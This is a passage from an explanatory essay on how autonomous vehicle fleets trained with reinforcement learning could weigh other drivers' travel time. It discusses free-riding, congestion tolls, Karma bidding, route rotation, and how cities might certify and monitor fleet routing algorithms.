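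This is odd, because β = 1 should be the best weight for the system. At that weight, an AV's reward is the difference reward for everyone's total, so any switch that improves that reward shortens the total by the same amount. If the AVs switched one at a time and measured their rewards exactly, the total could only fall.

So either the AVs failed to find good routes, or the published percentages measure something other than the total. Psarou and colleagues show that heavier weights changed the AVs' routes and lengthened their trips, but they didn't test why. At least three explanations are possible, all of them conjecture.

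Noise is one possible cause. The marginal cost is a sum of changes in 1,034 other trips, and removing one car can alter who catches a green light across half the town. If each of those trips shifted at random by about a second, the sum would have a standard deviation of about 32 seconds. That would add about 3 seconds of noise to the AV's reward when β is 0.1, and 16 seconds when β is 0.5. With that much noise, an AV might fail to learn even which route is fastest for itself. Longer training should help if this is the cause.

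The AVs could also get stuck in a bad combination of routes that no single car can improve. Suppose two cars each have a direct route and a detour. Car 1's direct route is the north road, and car 2's is the south road. The travel time on each road is 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it. Car 1's detour uses the south road plus a lane that takes another 15 minutes, and car 2's detour uses the north road plus a similar lane.

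If both cars take their detours, each trip takes 25 minutes. If car 1 then switches to the north road, its own trip falls to 20 minutes, but car 2's rises to 35. With β = 0, car 1 switches anyway. Car 2 then switches too, and both trips take 10 minutes. With β = 1, car 1 stays on its detour, because saving 5 minutes would add 10 minutes to car 2's trip. Counting each other's travel time therefore keeps both cars on 25-minute trips when 10-minute trips are possible. In this example, any β above one half has that effect.

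The third possibility is that the measure doesn't match the reward. The percentages appear to be averages of each vehicle's percentage change, so saving a minute on a 5-minute trip counts four times as much as saving a minute on a 20-minute trip, while the reward counts both minutes equally. AVs could therefore lower the total travel time while the average percentage got worse. The total in seconds for each β would show whether this happened.

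Starting the AVs' training with β = 1 from the routes they had learned with β = 0.1 could help separate the first two explanations. If traffic then got worse, that would rule out a bad starting point and make noise or too many cars switching at once the likelier cause.

### When more concern for others lowers welfare

Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, studies the same question in theory. Each player minimises its own cost plus r times the cost of everybody else, so r plays the part of β. The answer depends on how players use the roads:

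- If each player must pick a single route, more weight on others can make the total worse. There are games with linear costs in which bad equilibria exist only when r is large, as in the example of the two detours.
- If each player can divide its traffic over several routes and costs are linear, a higher r never raises the total cost.
- If there are so many players that each has a negligible effect, a higher r never raises the total cost, even when costs aren't linear.

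In the first case, Milchtaich proves that a higher r can't make the total worse if the players always end up in the state that maximises a function called the potential. Harm can arise when they get stuck in other equilibria. Some network shapes rule this out, and Milchtaich identifies a condition on the players' available routes that is enough to do so.

A large population of small drivers on the river network belongs to the third case. If all 1,000 drivers gave everybody else's time a weight of 0.1, the average trip would fall from 16.4 minutes to 15.7, which is 44% of the possible saving. A weight of 0.5 would achieve 94% of the possible saving. Raising the weight brings diminishing returns but, unlike in Ingolstadt, never makes traffic worse.

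When fleets divide their traffic over roads with nonlinear costs, more altruism can either help or hurt. In a two-player example from Milchtaich, it helps both players at some equilibria and hurts both at others. The equilibria where it hurts are unstable, meaning roughly that a small disturbance would drive the players away from them.

The theorems assume that every player has the same r, so they don't cover a socially minded fleet among human drivers who care only about their own trips and who change routes in response to the fleet.

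### Who bears the cost

An operator might agree that AVs should consider other drivers but still prefer that a rival's AVs do it. The Ingolstadt experiment provides some evidence on this, because Psarou and colleagues also gave the social reward to only some of the AVs.

The researchers wanted to save computing time. With about 414 AVs, 10,000 days of training would need 4.14 million extra simulations. They instead simulated 800,000 combinations of routes and calculated, for each AV, how much the average total travel time varied with its route. They gave the social reward, with β = 0.1, to the AVs with the highest scores. The others minimised their own travel time.

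| AVs with the social reward | Human drivers | AVs with the social reward | Other AVs | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66% | none | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| 10% at random | −1.60% | +3.45% | +3.78% | +0.54% |
| 10% most influential | −1.50% | −0.18% | +4.21% | +0.61% |
| 40% most influential | −1.25% | +3.30% | +4.10% | +0.76% |
| 50% most influential | −1.17% | +3.51% | +4.05% | +0.81% |
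| All | −1.06% | +3.79% | none | +0.88% |

The most influential 10% of AVs achieved 27% of the benefit to human drivers that all the AVs achieved together, while a random 10% achieved about 10%. The top 40% achieved 68%, and the researchers needed about 2.46 million extra simulations for this group, including the 800,000 used for the ranking.

The gap between −0.18% and +4.21% looks like free-riding, with about 41 AVs making room that the rest use, but those 41 weren't typical. Their routes affect many other vehicles, and they may have had less to gain from switching even under an individual reward. The table doesn't give the result for these 41 when every AV was selfish, so how much the social reward made them lose is unknown.

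The random 10% is a fairer test because on average these AVs should resemble the others. They gained 3.45%, compared with 3.78% for AVs that considered only themselves. The difference suggests free-riding, but it is less than half the standard deviation of either figure.

The rows for larger groups also suggest that the top 10% were unusual and that the social reward didn't hold back everyone who had it. When the top 40% had the social reward, they gained 3.30% on average. If the top 10% did no better than before, the other 30% must have gained about 4.5%, more than the AVs with individual rewards.

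Even so, an operator can't tell its customers that considerate routing has no downside for them. Most of the benefit may come from making a few members worse off, and the fleet's average doesn't show this. A single operator could compensate those members, but this would be harder in a city with several operators, since each would prefer the influential cars to belong to someone else.

### When human drivers respond

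In Ingolstadt, human drivers didn't react when AVs left space on a road. If they could re-route freely on the river network, they would fill that space. A fleet of 200 that minimises everyone's total travel time would send all its cars over B, and human drivers would move from B to A until only 45 of them were left on B. The two routes would then be equally fast, and everyone would be back at 16.4 minutes.

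A fleet can make a difference once it sends more than 245 cars over B. Suppose a fleet of 300 sends all its cars that way. The 700 human drivers, all on A, then take 14.8 minutes and the fleet takes 17.1, for an overall average of 15.5. With a members-only objective, the same fleet would have changed nobody's travel time, because 300 cars is below the threshold of 338. The social objective saves each outsider 1.6 minutes and adds 0.7 minutes to each member's trip.

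Members would have to accept trips 16% longer than the quickest available. In *Altruistic Autonomy*, Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues suppose that AV passengers agree to something similar, for example trips up to 20% longer than the quickest, in return for a cheaper ride. A planner may then assign AVs to any route within that limit, while human drivers always take the quickest.

In their example, three routes lead out of Beverly Hills. Without traffic, Coldwater Canyon takes 25 minutes, the 405 freeway 30 and Laurel Canyon 35. If Coldwater can't carry everybody, selfish drivers crowd onto it until it also takes 30 minutes, and only then start using the 405. A planner can prevent this by sending some AVs over the 405 from the start. The passengers in those AVs travel for 30 minutes, exactly 20% longer than the 25 minutes Coldwater still takes.

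In this model, a road runs freely up to its capacity and then jams, and a jammed road carries fewer cars per minute than a free one. A few helpful passengers can therefore shorten the average trip considerably. In simulations of two residential roads, the average trip takes about 495 seconds in a bad selfish equilibrium, 226 in the best one, and 114 with altruistic AVs. But passengers in the altruistic AVs had to accept trips up to 2.5 times as long as the quickest.

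A simulation with four roads assumed less generous passengers. Compared with the best selfish equilibrium, total travel time fell by 14% when AV passengers accepted trips 25% longer than the quickest, and by 16% when they accepted trips 50% longer. Moving from a bad selfish equilibrium to the best one saved far more, about two-thirds of total travel time, and required no altruism.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show how a planner would move traffic from one equilibrium to another. Lazar and colleagues addressed this in *Learning how to dynamically route autonomous vehicles on shared roads* (2021), where a planner uses reinforcement learning to route the AVs while human drivers react. *Altruistic Autonomy* considers only parallel roads, so it doesn't include human drivers who start elsewhere and have only one route, like the 30 on the main road in an earlier example.

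### Charging for delay

A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the delay they cause. Drivers then compare routes by their own travel time plus the toll, which is the comparison a planner would make. On the river network, the tolls at the system optimum equal 14.3 minutes of delay on route A and 7.6 on B. Only the difference affects which route drivers choose, so a toll on A alone would be enough. That toll would be about £1.33 if everyone values an hour at £12.

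The toll produces the system optimum but leaves every driver about 48p worse off before any revenue is returned. Drivers on A save 4.3 minutes, worth 86p, but pay £1.33. Drivers on B pay nothing but take 2.4 minutes longer. The toll collects about £794 each morning. Sharing this equally would give every driver 79p, making each about 31p better off than without the toll.

A fleet needs a different toll, because its operator already counts the delays among its own cars. When 100 fleet cars are on A at the user equilibrium, charging the operator for all 22.8 minutes of delay that each car causes would count the fleet's own 3.0 minutes twice. In the earlier notation, the right toll per fleet car is

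(q − f) × t′

The toll therefore falls as the fleet's share of the traffic on the road rises, and an operator that controlled every car would pay nothing. To set the toll, the authority must know how many cars each operator has on each road. Large companies would also pay less per car than small ones or private drivers on the same road, which might be efficient but would be hard to defend in public.

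A toll and a social term in the reward can give an AV the same incentives. Ramos and colleagues (2020), whose work Psarou and colleagues cite, put marginal-cost tolls into the rewards of simulated commuters who learned by trial and error. On real roads, an operator could quietly remove a social term from its reward, but it would still have to pay a toll.

A pound is also worth more to some people than to others. A driver who values an hour at £30 will pay £1.33 to save 6.7 minutes, and one who values it at £6 will take the slow road. Psarou is studying an alternative called Karma, in which people bid for routes with an artificial currency that they can't buy. Earlier work found that Karma could match the travel times of money tolls while being fairer to people on low incomes. Bidding well is difficult, so Psarou is testing whether learning agents could do it on people's behalf.

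Hoffmann and colleagues point out that whether Karma reaches the system optimum depends on how the auctions are tuned to the population. But Karma does respond to urgency, so a person late for a hospital appointment can bid more to get there quickly.

### Taking turns on the slow road

The Wardropian cycles of Hoffmann and colleagues, mentioned earlier, keep traffic at the system optimum every day without using money or bids. They rotate drivers between routes until the drivers' average travel times are equal.

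The simplest cycle puts all the drivers in a list and moves each one to the next driver's route every day. It always works, but it takes as many days as there are drivers. If the numbers of drivers on the routes have a common divisor, drivers can move along the list by that many places each day, which shortens the cycle.

On the river network, 597 and 403 have no common divisor except 1, so the cycle would last 1,000 days. Rounding to 600 and 400 gives a common divisor of 200 and a cycle of five days, three on A and two on B. Rounding adds about half a minute a day to the 1,000 drivers' combined travel time, so the exact optimum doesn't justify making them wait almost three years for fairness.

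Finding the shortest cycles is computationally hard in general, so Hoffmann and colleagues also propose a greedy rule that gives the next day's fastest routes to the drivers who have lost most so far. The rule doesn't guarantee equal averages, but it works when the set of drivers or the traffic changes from day to day. In Barcelona, Anaheim and Sioux Falls, less than 7% of the initial inequity remained after ten days. Coordination saved 670 vehicle-hours in the Barcelona simulation.

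The scheme needs only one instruction per driver per day, so it could work with human drivers who follow an app. The researchers say it would take a separate study to find out which cycles people would accept.

Taking turns on the slower route spreads the burden among members but doesn't reduce it. Suppose a fleet of 500 on the river network minimises the total travel time of members and outsiders, while the 500 outsiders choose their own routes. All the outsiders take A, and the fleet puts 97 cars on A and 403 on B. Outsiders take 12.1 minutes every day. Members use B about four days in five and average 17.5 minutes, which is 1.1 minutes more than if the fleet didn't exist.

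No rota can fix that, because outsiders have taken most of the places on the fast road. The outsiders save about 2,140 minutes in total and the members lose about 550, so a toll on A could collect enough of the outsiders' gain to compensate the members. Without this compensation, a fleet that takes outsiders fully into account would struggle to keep its customers.

### Certifying and monitoring routing algorithms

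In their position paper, Psarou and colleagues argue that city authorities should work with machine-learning researchers to monitor and evaluate the routing algorithms that car companies propose, and should make sure these algorithms are fair and keep the whole network efficient. Their warning assumes that operators will use multi-agent reinforcement learning to choose routes for many cars at once. Companies already operate AVs in several cities, but the paper's evidence comes from simulations, not from those companies' routing systems.

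In *Autonomous Vehicle Fleets as Public Infrastructure*, Gilbert suggests that central control could help by balancing traffic between routes across a whole city and making way for emergency vehicles. But Gilbert also argues that safety certification is already weak, because companies write their own definitions of the conditions in which their cars can drive safely and hire government contractors to help their designs pass. A routing certificate would be open to the same problem if the operator chose the test.

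A city could choose the test instead, and the benchmark *URB*, from Akman and colleagues, provides real road networks on which to run a company's algorithm. Whether the algorithm passed could depend on how the test models human drivers. On the river network, a fleet of 100 with a members-only objective harms drivers who stick to their habits but has no effect on drivers who re-route freely. Psarou and colleagues say there is no accurate model of how people choose routes. A certificate would also go out of date if the cars kept learning after the test.

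Monitoring real traffic avoids having to predict what human drivers will do, but the effects are small. Suppose a city's average trip time varies by 5% from day to day. For the 1.66% increase for human drivers in Ingolstadt to be twice its standard error, the city would need about 73 days of data from before the AVs arrived and 73 from after. Distinguishing a fleet with β = 0 from one with β = 0.1 would take more than 550 days of each. In the meantime, roadworks, school holidays and new housing would change traffic by more than the difference being measured.

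A controlled trial would be more informative. Each week, the operator could randomly choose which of two routing objectives to use while the city measured everyone's travel times. Comparing nearby weeks would remove most of the effect of seasons and construction. But human drivers may take longer than a week to adapt, so the trial could miss some of the harm or benefit.

The city would also need the fleet's routes. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues that companies developing private technology on public roads put the public at some risk and owe it an immediate benefit in return, and proposes that they share the data they collect. Detailed records could show an operator's rivals where its customers travel and reveal where passengers live. Counts of fleet cars on each road every few minutes would usually be enough to measure congestion.

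One proposal to monitor robotaxis, published in the New York policy journal Vital City, would require companies to report crashes and miles driven wherever they operate, and to share video of serious crashes. Regulators could then order an unsafe company off the roads. These reports would help with safety, but they would not reveal whether a fleet that drives safely adds a few seconds to everyone else's trip.

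A city with congestion may not have authority over AVs. According to slides from MIT, American states write the law while cities bear the consequences. States want uniform rules that companies can follow everywhere, while cities point to local effects on congestion, public transport and equity. The slides also describe a cycle of inaction, in which cities hold back for fear that the state will overrule them.

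A city without the power to certify an algorithm might still be able to set conditions when an operator needs something from it, such as kerb space or access to a station. It could ask for counts of cars on each road and a commitment to keep the fleet off certain streets at certain hours. A street ban is crude because it also stops trips that would delay nobody, but an inspector can check compliance by watching the street.
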